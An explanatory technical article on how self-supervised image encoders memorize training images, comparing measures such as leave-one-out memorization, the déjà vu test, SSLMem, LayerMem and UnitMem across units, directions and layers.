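# Whether self-supervised image encoders memorize individual training images in single units or only in class-level directions

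## Encoders, units, directions and the two questions being asked

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. Programs that classify, search or segment images can use these numbers instead of the raw pixels, and then need far fewer labelled examples. In supervised training, people attach a label such as "truck" to every image, and the network learns to predict the label. In self-supervised training, the network learns from the images alone, often from very large collections scraped from the web.

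Self-supervised image encoders retain traces of particular training images, but researchers disagree about where those traces are. Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary, because "single units" and "class-level directions" are answers to different questions.

### How an encoder learns without labels

The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Training runs in batches. For each of the N images in a batch, a program makes two augmentations, that is, two randomly altered views: it cuts out a crop, stretches the crop back to full size, shifts the colours and blurs the result. The encoder maps each of the 2N views to a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps the representation to a shorter vector z. Two views of one image form a positive pair;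 the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives. For a view i and its partner j, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when the partner's vector comes closer and when the negatives move away. Take a batch of two images, so that each view has one partner and two negatives, and set τ to 0.5. With a similarity of 0.8 to the partner and of 0.2 and 0 to the negatives, the loss is about 0.41. Raising the partner's similarity to 1.0 brings it down to about 0.29. Real batches are much larger: at 8,192 images, each positive pair competes with 16,382 negatives. After training, engineers throw the projection head away and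 keep the encoder.

This loss does not refer to classes. The network must match a view to its partner among thousands of others, so any trait peculiar to one image can help. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution and that colour histograms alone suffice to tell images apart, so a network trained on crops with no other changes may match them by colour. Randomly changing the colours of each crop makes colour much less useful for matching.

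Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, use earlier theory to explain why class structure still appears. Two images of the same class probably have overlapping sets of augmentations. For example, a tight crop around one car's wheel can look almost exactly like a tight crop around another's. If training brings every view of an image to within a distance c of that image's own representation, a view that both cars share lies within c of each car's representation, so by the triangle inequality the two representations lie within 2c of each other. The same procedure can therefore produce features that many cars share and features that belong to one photograph, and the loss alone doesn't show which of these a given part of the network has learned.

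Other methods learn without contrasting different images. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output on other views of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed with SimSiam that pulling two views together works without negatives, as long as no gradient flows back through one of the two branches. Otherwise, the network soon gives every image the same output. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by filling in missing pixels. The encoder receives only about a quarter of an image's patches, and a second network, used only during pretraining,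 reconstructs the rest.

### Units, activations and directions

An encoder processes an image in layers. A unit is one neuron of a fully connected layer or one channel of a convolutional layer, and its activation is a single number for a given image. Because a channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image, *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) averages over the grid. In vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, the paper averages a neuron's output over the patches. Its networks are small enough to examine unit by unit. ResNet9, the convolutional network in many of its experiments, has 32 channels in its first convolutional layer and 256 in its last.

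A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, with weights whose squares sum to one by convention. An image's projection onto a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the weight for that unit. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "single direction" for both single units and weighted combinations of units.

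Imagine a layer of three units and five images:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Projection on (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Car B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Car C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Truck | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Frog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

Car A's projection, for instance, is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.6.

A class is a category that people use to label images, such as "car". A concept is any property that a set of images can share, even if they belong to different classes. Cars and trucks, for example, both have wheels. In the example, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) tracks wheels, since every vehicle has a value above 2 and the frog does not. Neither unit in the combination could do this alone, because unit 1 has the same activation for the truck as for the frog, and unit 2 has the same activation for two of the cars as for the frog. A class-level concept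 direction is a direction like this one, whose value tracks something that many images of a class have in common.

In a real network nobody knows the weights in advance, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find them from examples. To get a direction for "striped", they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, train a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations for the two sets, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Any random set of images also yields a vector this way, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and reject a concept if its effect is not consistent across runs.

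The linear probe is similar but uses class labels instead of concept examples. Alain and Bengio proposed it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study the layers of a network. It is now the usual way to evaluate self-supervised encoders. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations with labels, and measure accuracy on new images. SimCLR reached 76.5% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. High accuracy means that the classes can be read along some directions, but it doesn't show whether any single unit encodes a class or what else the representation contains.

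A clean class direction does not show that a representation has lost the differences between individual images. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) studies two equally common classes in a representation whose coordinates have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another. In this case, the probe's direction is exactly the line between the two class averages. Images of a class can sit close together along that line and still lie far apart in every other direction.

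A unit is only one of infinitely many directions in a representation, so the claim that units are special needs evidence. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that matched single units in a late layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The count fell by 80% when the representation was rotated, which keeps all of its information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared deleting units with deleting randomly rotated directions and found that units are more specialized towards particular classes. The difference in effect on accuracy over all classes together was small. Both experiments used networks trained with labels, so their results may not carry over to self-supervised encoders.

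### What is stored, and in what form

A claim about memory in an encoder must address two questions: whether the network stored something shared by a class or something specific to one image, and whether that information shows in one unit or only in a direction across many units.

The five imaginary images contain every combination. Unit 1 has an activation of 3 for each car and 1 for everything else, so a single unit distinguishes the class. The wheel direction carries shared content across two units. Unit 3 is active only for Car B. Only a combination of two units distinguishes Car C. Its activation matches the other cars' in unit 1 and the truck's in unit 2, but its projection of 4.2 is well separated from the rest.

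Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, produced the pattern of Car C in very small artificial networks. They squeezed inputs of 10,000 numbers through two hidden units. When the training set was small, the networks arranged the training examples like the corners of a regular polygon, so that each example had a direction of its own across the same two units. (Superposition is the authors' term for packing more features into a layer than it has units.)

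| | In one unit | In a direction across many units |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared by a class** | A unit in AlexNet that matches one visual concept (*Network Dissection*) | The direction for "striped", which zebras share (Kim and colleagues) |
| **Peculiar to one image** | A unit that is highly active for one training image and hardly at all for the others (Wang and colleagues) | A training example with its own direction across two shared units (Henighan and colleagues) |

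"Single units" specifies how information is represented but not what the information is, while "class-level directions" specifies both. Treating these as the only two options leaves out single units that detect classes, for which there is good evidence from supervised networks, and individual images represented across many units. Ruling out one option therefore does not establish the other. Showing that a unit does not detect a class does not show that it stores an image, and finding no image in any single unit does not show that the encoder keeps only what classes share.

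Older evidence about units and directions is easy to misread in the same way. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the question back to neuroscience, where recordings from the human medial temporal lobe found single neurons that fired selectively for one person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. A rival theory held that whole populations of cells carry the information. Many photographs can show the same person, so such a neuron supports single-unit coding of shared content but has no bearing on whether a network stores one particular photograph. Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had to memorize randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones when the researchers silenced units one after another. These networks also lost accuracy faster under random noise across all units at once, so the finding links memorization to directions in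 general, not specifically to single units.

For diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts, the argument is only about the form memorization takes, because everyone involved accepts that the models reproduce some training images. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that very different activation patterns can lead to the same memorized image, and concludes that such images only appear to be stored in particular places. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) finds the signals concentrated in a small set of attention heads (groups of units inside a transformer layer) near the input. Those heads contain 61.4% of the neurons that an earlier method flagged. Generators and encoders do different jobs, so neither result transfers directly to encoders, but together they show that researchers can agree that a model memorizes images and still disagree about the form.

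Both questions are in dispute for self-supervised encoders. Wang and colleagues claim that a significant fraction of units respond to features unique to individual training images. Their evidence rests on UnitMem, which measures how far a unit's highest response to one image exceeds its average response to the others. Such units may instead detect shared concepts that are rare or unusually strong in one image, or memory of an image may be spread across many units, as in the toy networks. Activations alone are not enough to tell. In the imaginary example, Unit 3 may be active for Car B because the encoder trained on that photograph, or because the unit responds to any convertible and Car B is the only convertible among the five.

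The answer matters for privacy, pruning and the interpretation of UnitMem scores. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues point to evidence that encoders can disclose private information about their training images. An encoder's owner who wants to remove one photograph could in principle switch off a unit if the photograph were stored there, but would damage much else if it were spread across a layer. Engineers who prune networks, deleting units to make them smaller, need to know whether a highly selective unit is a useless remnant of one picture or a detector that other images rely on. *Captured by Captions* (2025) applied UnitMem to CLIP, which learns from images with captions, and *MultiMem* (2026) applied it to a model that also learns from sound. Both interpret a high value as memorization of individual data points, which is correct only if the units do not detect something that many images share.

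## What counts as remembering one image rather than knowing its class

Unit 3's activations could not show whether it stores the photograph of Car B or detects convertibles. Determining this requires knowing how the unit would behave if that photograph had not been in the training set. The main definitions of memorization start by comparing behavior with and without an image in the training set, but they apply this comparison to a whole network or layer.

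### Leaving one image out

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put the comparison into a formula for classifiers trained with labels:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=P\big(h(x)=y \mid h\ \text{trained on}\ S\big)-P\big(h(x)=y \mid h\ \text{trained on}\ S\ \text{without}\ x\big)$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x$ is one of its images and $y$ is its label. Training is partly random, for example in the starting weights, so the formula compares how often the trained classifier $h$ labels $x$ correctly when $x$ is in the training set and when it is not. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, credits Feldman with the first formal definition of memorization.

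If 98% of classifiers label a plain photograph of a car correctly after training on it, and 97% do without it, its score is the difference, 0.01. For a photograph of a car half buried in snow, 95% and 20% would give a score of 0.75. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Classifiers trained on these photographs label both correctly almost every time, so a correct label isn't enough to tell which one was memorized.

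Feldman also gave a reason to expect memorization. A class contains many kinds of image, such as birds in the sky, birds in foliage and close-ups of birds. Many kinds are rare, and some have only one example in the training set. No learning procedure can tell from that one example whether it is an oddity or belongs to a kind that will appear again, so the procedure that does best on new images memorizes both. In Feldman's numerical example, a data set holds 50,000 examples from 50,000 possible kinds, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and a procedure that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

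A feature can both store one image and detect a concept. If Car B is the only convertible in the training set, an encoder trained without it may have no feature for convertibles. Under the leave-one-out definition, a convertible feature learned from Car B then counts as memory of that image, even though it also detects every later convertible. A high score shows that the information came from one photograph, but not how widely it applies.

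Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found many such cases. Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs for a data set of 50,000 images, so they trained 2,000 classifiers on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, which left each image out of about 600 training sets. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more, and these were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled pictures. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image clearly raised accuracy on a test image of the same class. The two images in most pairs were visibly alike, and 1,298 test images depended strongly on just one training image.

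Feldman and Zhang trained their classifiers with labels, but one of their results is also relevant to self-supervised encoders. To save time, they tried retraining only the last layer, on top of a fixed representation learned from the whole data set. This method failed completely to detect memorized examples. They concluded that most of the memorization happens in the deep representation, which is the part of a network that self-supervised training produces.

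### Why low loss and recognition are not enough

Measuring an encoder's loss on an image takes less compute than a leave-one-out comparison, which needs a second encoder, but a low loss is not enough to show that the encoder remembers that image. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) used loss to infer whether an image had been in a masked-image encoder's training data. They hid parts of the image, had the model reconstruct them, and measured the error. Errors tend to be lower for training images, and the attack beat earlier methods. But a clear blue sky is easy to reconstruct whether or not the encoder trained on that photograph. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) similarly object that in all attacks of this type, a low value suggests that an image was in the training set but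 gives no concrete evidence about that image.

The same caution applies to alignment, the closeness of an image's augmented views in the representation. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues compared each image's alignment with its memorization score. The images with the closest views did not have the highest scores, and high scores occurred at many levels of alignment. An image that resembles many others has closely aligned views in any well-trained encoder. In a masked autoencoder, memorization kept rising even after loss and accuracy levelled off at a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data).

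Recognizing an individual does not prove memory either. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested pretrained encoders for brain scans and found that their representations can be used to re-identify patients. On one collection of scans, even the encoder with the lowest risk had a re-identification rate above 89%. For another encoder, three anatomical descriptors alone re-identified patients nearly as well as the full representation. Two scans of the same brain look alike, so an encoder could match them without having trained on either. The result is a serious privacy finding, but showing that any of it depends on memory of a training scan would require a reference encoder.

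### Recovering an object from its background

Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, built a test around what someone could learn about a training image from part of it. If an encoder has memorized an image, a crop of the background may be enough to reveal the object in front. The test has four steps:

1. Divide ImageNet into three sets with no image in common. Train one encoder on set A and another, in the same way, on set B. Keep a third set of 500,000 labelled images as a public set.
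2. Take an image from A and cut out the largest crop that avoids the object, using the boxes that annotators drew around objects.
3. Compute the crop's representation in the encoder trained on A. Find the 100 public images with the nearest representations and take a majority vote of their labels.
4. Do the same with the encoder trained on B, which serves as the reference encoder.

If both votes give the right label, the background suggests the object, as a basketball player suggests a basketball. If only the encoder trained on A gives the right label, the image counts as memorized. Only by chance should the reference encoder be right when the encoder trained on A is wrong, so the frequency of such cases estimates the noise.

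Meehan and colleagues focused on VICReg, a self-supervised method that gives different views of an image similar representations while keeping the coordinates of the representation varied and uncorrelated. For the 1% of crops whose neighbours agreed most on a label, the neighbours' vote gave the correct label nearly 95% of the time. After 1,000 epochs, more than 15% of the images counted as memorized, while the reverse case stayed under 5%. From the difference, they concluded that VICReg had memorized at least 10% of its training set.

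Longer training made the effect much stronger. The accuracy gap between the two encoders on their most confident 20% of crops rose from under 10 points at 250 epochs to over 30 at 1,000. The usual check for overfitting, which compares a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images, did not reveal this increase, because the difference changed by only a few points over the same period.

Two photographs of dams illustrate the distinction the test draws. In one, the background crop contains a piece of concrete structure, and both encoders place it near other dams. The crop from the other photograph contains only water. The reference encoder places it near things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, but the encoder trained on the photograph places it only near dams. Meehan and colleagues first looked for classes in which the effect was strong, then selected images by a fixed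 rule, taking those with the largest difference in confidence between the encoders.

The link between that patch of water and dams depends on the one photograph, even though many images share the class label "dam". The memory shifts the crop's representation towards a region where other dams already lie. A single image can therefore leave a trace along a class-level concept direction, so a signal in such a direction does not rule out instance-level memory.

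In other cases the neighbours revealed more than the class. ImageNet uses one label for both European and American badgers. For four training images of badgers, the background crop contained no sign of the animal, yet the nearest public images in a VICReg encoder showed badgers of the right species. The reference encoder did not reproduce this. For pictures of aircraft carriers, the neighbours matched whether the ship was seen from the side or from the front. Because no labels exist for such details, Meehan and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the 40 most confident images of each class. The examples show that such recovery can happen, but not how often it does.

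These figures come from the output of the projection head, not from the encoder. When Meehan and colleagues moved back through VICReg's head layer by layer, most of the effect disappeared, and at the encoder's output it was close to zero. The 95% figure therefore describes VICReg during training better than the encoder that people later use. SimCLR showed a weaker effect that was about as large in the encoder as in the head. Meehan and colleagues could reconstruct some training images even from an encoder with a low score.

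### SSLMem: comparing how closely views lie together

The déjà vu test needs labels, and it needs training images with a foreground and a background. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for any self-supervised method. They kept Feldman's comparison and replaced the correct label with alignment, which every method they studied encourages in some form. For an image x, SSLMem is

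$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{A}(S\setminus x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[d(g(x'),g(x''))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(S)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}(S)$ stands for training on the set $S$, f is an encoder trained on x, g is a reference encoder, x′ and x″ are two random augmentations of x, and d is the ordinary straight-line distance. If two views lie 0.8 apart on average in the reference encoder and 0.5 apart in the encoder trained on the image, the score is 0.3 before scaling. To compare methods, Wang, Kaleem and colleagues first scale each representation to length one and then divide the differences by their range over all the images.

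In practice they train f and g on sets that overlap. With CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the two encoders share 40,000 images. Another 5,000, the candidates, go only to f, and the last 5,000 go only to g. A fourth group comes from the test set, and neither encoder trains on it. For a masked autoencoder, the mean scores over 5,000 images from each group were:

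| Group | In f's training set | In g's training set | Mean SSLMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Yes | No | 0.307 |
| Shared images | Yes | Yes | −0.001 |
| Test images | No | No | 0.100 |
| Images only for g | No | Yes | −0.312 |

The signs are mostly what the definition predicts, and the scores for f's images and g's images are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. The exception is the score of 0.100 for the test images. Both encoders trained on 45,000 images from the same source, so neither should have an advantage on new ones. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues describe the scores for this group as close to zero, but their statistical test shows that the mean is clearly above zero. They point out that both encoders trained on the shared images and neither trained on the test images. This may explain why the two groups differ, but not why f has an advantage on the test images.

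One possible explanation is that this particular f pulls views of any image together more tightly than this particular g, which would make the candidates' mean of 0.307 too high by up to a third. But a uniform advantage of 0.1 would also have moved the mean for g's images towards zero, and that mean is −0.312, about as far from zero as the candidates' mean. The candidates' mean is therefore probably sound, and it varied by only about 0.013 over three repetitions of the experiment. A score of 0.1 for a single image, however, is weak evidence that the encoder memorized it.

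The experiment also departs from the definition by leaving out 5,000 images at once, because removing one at a time would mean training new encoders for every image. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues replaced the 5,000 with other images. Removing them without replacement made the reference encoder worse at aligning views in general, which would have inflated every score. With the replacements, the reference encoder trains on about as many cars, ships and frogs as the other encoder, so general knowledge of each class should cancel out.

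Anything that several candidates share and the other images lack does not cancel. If a candidate has one near-duplicate among the 50,000 images, there is about a 10% chance that the duplicate is also a candidate, in which case each one's score reflects the effect of training on both. There is about an 80% chance that the duplicate is among the shared images, which lowers the candidate's score. In an experiment with SimCLR, changing the overlap made little difference to the average score, which was 0.325 with 10,000 candidates, 0.339 with 5,000 and 0.337 with 2,500. Scores for individual images are less reliable because they come from a single division of the data and a few encoders, whereas Feldman and Zhang averaged over thousands.

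A test with differential privacy supports the view that the score tracks the influence of single images. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the result by capping its effect on each update and adding noise. Under a loose privacy limit, the average score of a masked autoencoder fell from 0.307 to 0.182, and under a stricter one it fell to 0.107. Accuracy also fell, from 69% to 54% and then 34%, so the score may have dropped partly because the encoders learned less overall.

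### Atypical images

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues found the highest scores among atypical images, such as oddly written digits and unusual pictures of cars and ships. They again explain this by overlapping augmentations. Training on other cars already makes the reference encoder place an ordinary car's views close together, so training on that car as well changes little. An atypical image has no similar images in the training set to pull its views together in the reference encoder, so the difference between the two encoders is large.

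This matches what Feldman and Zhang found with labels. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues scored the same 5,000 images with both SSLMem and a Feldman-style measure on a network trained with labels. The two measures shared 44% of their 200 highest-ranked images, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Different self-supervised methods agreed only loosely on the order of the images, with rank correlations between 0.21 and 0.26 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlations between self-supervised and supervised networks were about 0.1. An image's score therefore depends on the training method as well as on the image.

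Memory of atypical images can also be useful, as Feldman's theory predicts. When Wang, Kaleem and colleagues removed the 20,000 most memorized images from an encoder's ImageNet training data, its linear-probe accuracy fell from 68.2% to 58.9%. Removing 20,000 random images lowered it only to 62.9%. By contrast, *MultiMem* reports that models combining images with text, sound or video generalize worse the more they memorize. For image encoders, the result fits the case of the lone convertible, where what the network learns from one photograph also helps with others. It also means that atypical images are a poor test for distinguishing a stored photograph from a rare concept with one example, because both would be expected to produce a high score.

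### Memory at each layer

LayerMem applies the same comparison inside the network. Wang and colleagues take the output of layer l in both encoders, measure the average distance between an image's views in each, and normalize the difference:

$$\mathrm{SSLMem}'_l(x)=\frac{D_{g,l}(x)-D_{f,l}(x)}{D_{g,l}(x)+D_{f,l}(x)}$$

Here D is the average distance between views, and LayerMem is the mean of this value over a set of images. A score of 0 means the views are equally far apart in both encoders, and a score near 1 means they almost coincide in the encoder trained on the image. Wang and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but the score is negative whenever the views are closer together in the reference encoder. LayerMem and SSLMem scores are not on the same scale, because LayerMem divides by a sum and SSLMem divides by a range.

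In a ResNet9 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10, LayerMem rose steadily with depth:

| Images | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random training images | 0.091 | 0.183 | 0.308 |
| 50 most memorized | 0.144 | 0.402 | 0.817 |
| 50 least memorized | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.073 |

Under the formula, a score of 0.308 means that an image's views lie almost twice as far apart in the reference encoder. A score of 0.817 means they lie about ten times as far apart, and 0.073 means only about 16% further. Wang and colleagues chose the 50 most memorized images by their SSLMem scores, so a high value at the last layer is partly a result of that selection. But the contrast between the two groups is too large to dismiss, and it already appears in the first layer.

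Each layer's output depends on all the layers before it, so Wang and colleagues also report how much the score increases from one layer to the next. For the random images, every convolutional layer added between 0.027 and 0.034 to the score, so the memory builds up gradually across layers. In a small vision transformer, the fully connected layers scored somewhat higher than the attention layers, at 0.303 against 0.281 in the last block.

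The layers do not all memorize the same images. Of the 100 most memorized images in layer 7 of the ResNet9, 94 were also among the top 100 in layer 8, but layers 1 and 8 had only 16 in common. An image can be memorized strongly in an early layer but only to an ordinary degree in the last. A test of whether a unit holds a memorized image should therefore use memorization scores from that unit's layer, since scores from the final output may pick out different images.

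### Where the measures disagree

The déjà vu test and SSLMem both depend on a reference encoder, but they look for different signs of memory. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues applied both to the same kinds of encoder:

| Encoder | SSLMem, CIFAR10 | Déjà vu, CIFAR10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà vu, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 | 27.4% | 0.271 | 21.3% |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5% | 0.309 | 20.1% |
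| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2% | 0.311 | 20.6% |

The masked autoencoder (MAE) scores lowest on SSLMem but highest on the déjà vu test. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues suggest that filling in missing patches teaches MAE strong links between backgrounds and objects, which the déjà vu test relies on. The déjà vu gap is about two points on CIFAR10 and smaller on ImageNet, not far outside the variation between repeated runs, although they call MAE's scores much higher. The average rankings do reverse, but the gap is too small to support much theory.

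The two measures disagree more clearly on networks trained with labels. In Meehan and colleagues' experiments, such a network had a lower déjà vu score than every self-supervised method except one. On SSLMem, a network trained with labels scored 0.398 on CIFAR10 after 100 epochs, higher than DINO's 0.314 after the same number. The data sets differ, but the definitions may also explain the disagreement. Fitting an image's label should lead a network to place all of the image's views together, and SSLMem registers this even if the background alone would never reveal the object.

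*Captured by Captions* favors alignment-based measures over the déjà vu test because that test considers only objects and must separate memory from correlations in the data. The first objection is fair, since a spatial arrangement or a texture can also be peculiar to one image. The second gives alignment less of an advantage than it seems to, because alignment alone cannot separate a memorized image from an easy one, and SSLMem needs a reference encoder to do so.

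The déjà vu definition also differs somewhat from the leave-one-out definition, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that an image can meet either one without the other. Suppose that a basketball court makes "basketball" the best guess, but an encoder trained without a certain photograph doesn't make that guess. If training on the photograph corrects this, the image is memorized in the leave-one-out sense but not in the déjà vu sense, because the correlation between courts and basketballs would have been enough on its own to make the guess. For methods that generalize well, learning theory predicts that the two definitions give similar overall rates of memorization.

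### Larger and released encoders

The SSLMem and LayerMem figures above come from encoders trained on at most about 100,000 images, and most of the déjà vu figures come from encoders trained on 300,000. Released encoders have usually been trained on far more. Measuring them in the same way would require training a second encoder on similar data, which would be very expensive. Kokhlikyan and colleagues avoid this by replacing this reference encoder with a simpler model that only has to guess the object from the background crop. They tried an ordinary image classifier trained on crops from other images, and a statistical model that works from a list of things visible in the crop.

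They first checked the method on encoders trained on 300,000 images, where they could also run the original test. The classifier led to similar overall scores for VICReg and Barlow Twins, a related method, and both tests found much less memorization in DINO. They then tested released versions of the three encoders, which were trained on all of ImageNet, about 1.3 million images. All three showed déjà vu memorization, but less than the encoders trained on the smaller set.

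Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the released encoders to better generalization from a larger training set, although Meehan and colleagues had found almost no change between 100,000 and 500,000 training images. Differences in training may also have contributed, because the number of epochs strongly affected the earlier results. Either way, the older percentages are poor estimates for a released encoder and are probably too high.

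Results for single images are much less reliable than the averages. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared the reference encoders of the original test and found that the sets of images whose objects the encoders guessed correctly overlapped by only about 40%. The same image could therefore count as memorized with one reference encoder and merely correlated with another. The simpler models may also miss correlations that an encoder would find, which makes memorization look more common than it is, or they may memorize some of their own training data.

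For models that learn from images with captions, the evidence covers larger training sets. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested a released CLIP model trained on about 15 million image-caption pairs, using its response to a caption to recover the objects in the matching image. The share of training images on which the model did better than the reference was about 7 percentage points larger than the share on which it did worse. Memorization therefore persists at that scale, but the test recovered objects through captions, so it provides little evidence about how a purely visual encoder would behave on hundreds of millions of images.

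Together with the earlier experiments, this is good evidence that whole representations, and the layers before them, retain information about individual training images. The tests cannot show how that information is distributed among the units, because they all reduce a layer to distances, either between views of one image or between a crop and the public images. For example, the distance between two views of a photograph is 1 if they differ by 1 in one unit and agree in three others, and it is also √(4 × 0.25) = 1 if they differ by 0.5 in each of the four units.

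The same holds for a whole layer, because a rotation like the one in *Network Dissection* leaves every distance unchanged. An encoder that stored a photograph in one unit would get exactly the same scores as a rotated copy that spread the trace over the whole layer. Wang and colleagues themselves consider measures based on output representations unsuitable for fine-grained localization, and they designed UnitMem to examine units one at a time.

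## Measuring how selective a unit is for an image or a class

UnitMem reduces a unit's activations for thousands of images to one number. Wang and colleagues adapted it from an index of class selectivity, which came from neuroscience. The formula hardly changed, but UnitMem compares single images instead of whole classes. A high value can have several causes.

### From nerve cells to single images

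Neuroscientists measure how selective a cell is by subtracting its response to the alternatives from its response to the stimulus it prefers, then dividing by the sum of the two. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex fires 30 times a second when a bar moves to the right and 10 times a second when it moves to the left. Its selectivity index is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. A cell that fires 3 times a second and 1 time a second has the same index, because dividing by the sum removes the overall level of activity. Firing rates cannot be negative, so the index runs from 0, for a cell with no preference, to 1, for one that responds only to the preferred stimulus.

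Morcos and colleagues applied this idea to classes of images. For each unit, they averaged the activations over the test images of each class, then compared the highest class average, μ_max, with the average over all the other classes, μ_−max:

$$\text{class selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

They warned that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score. To check their results, they also used mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about an image's class, across all classes. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information.

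Wang and colleagues made three changes to turn this index into UnitMem. They replaced classes with single images, which removes the need for labels. They used training images instead of test images, and they averaged each image's activation over several augmentations. If $\mu_u(x)$ is this average for unit u and image x, and $x_k$ is the image for which it is highest, then

$$\mathrm{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_u(x_k)-\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq k}\mu_u(x_i)}{\mu_u(x_k)+\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq k}\mu_u(x_i)}$$

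For comparison, they also defined ClassMem, which is class selectivity computed on training images. If $\tilde{\mu}_u(c)$ is the unit's mean activation over the training images of class c, and $c^*$ is the class with the highest mean, then

$$\mathrm{ClassMem}(u)=\frac{\tilde{\mu}_u(c^*)-\operatorname{mean}_{c\neq c^*}\tilde{\mu}_u(c)}{\tilde{\mu}_u(c^*)+\operatorname{mean}_{c\neq c^*}\tilde{\mu}_u(c)}$$

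Unlike LayerMem, neither index uses a reference encoder, so each needs only one pass of the images through one encoder. But without a reference encoder, UnitMem cannot show whether a unit is selective for an image because the encoder was trained on it.

### Augmentations and negative activations

Wang and colleagues average over ten augmented views of each image, using the same augmentations as in training. They cite privacy research suggesting that these views leave a stronger trace in a model than the original image does. Without augmentations, UnitMem was consistently lower in both a self-supervised encoder and a supervised network. For a SimCLR encoder, weaker augmentations or a different set of similar strength gave almost the same scores. The choice of augmentations mattered more for the supervised network, which scored highest with those used in its own training.

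The published formula for ClassMem does not average over augmentations. If the experiments followed it, a comparison of the two indices slightly favors UnitMem.

Using the median of the other images' activations instead of the mean gave very similar results. With the median, any unit that is silent for more than half of the images scores exactly 1, so the agreement suggests that few units in that encoder were silent for most images. This is plausible, because averaging over ten views and over every position in a channel's grid leaves few exact zeros. Most units then have some background activity, which strongly affects both indices.

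Like the index for nerve cells, UnitMem stays between 0 and 1 only if activations cannot be negative. This holds in a convolutional network if activations are measured after the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Many transformers instead use GELU, which can output small negative values. If a unit's highest activation is 1 and its mean for the other images is −0.1, the formula gives 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22.

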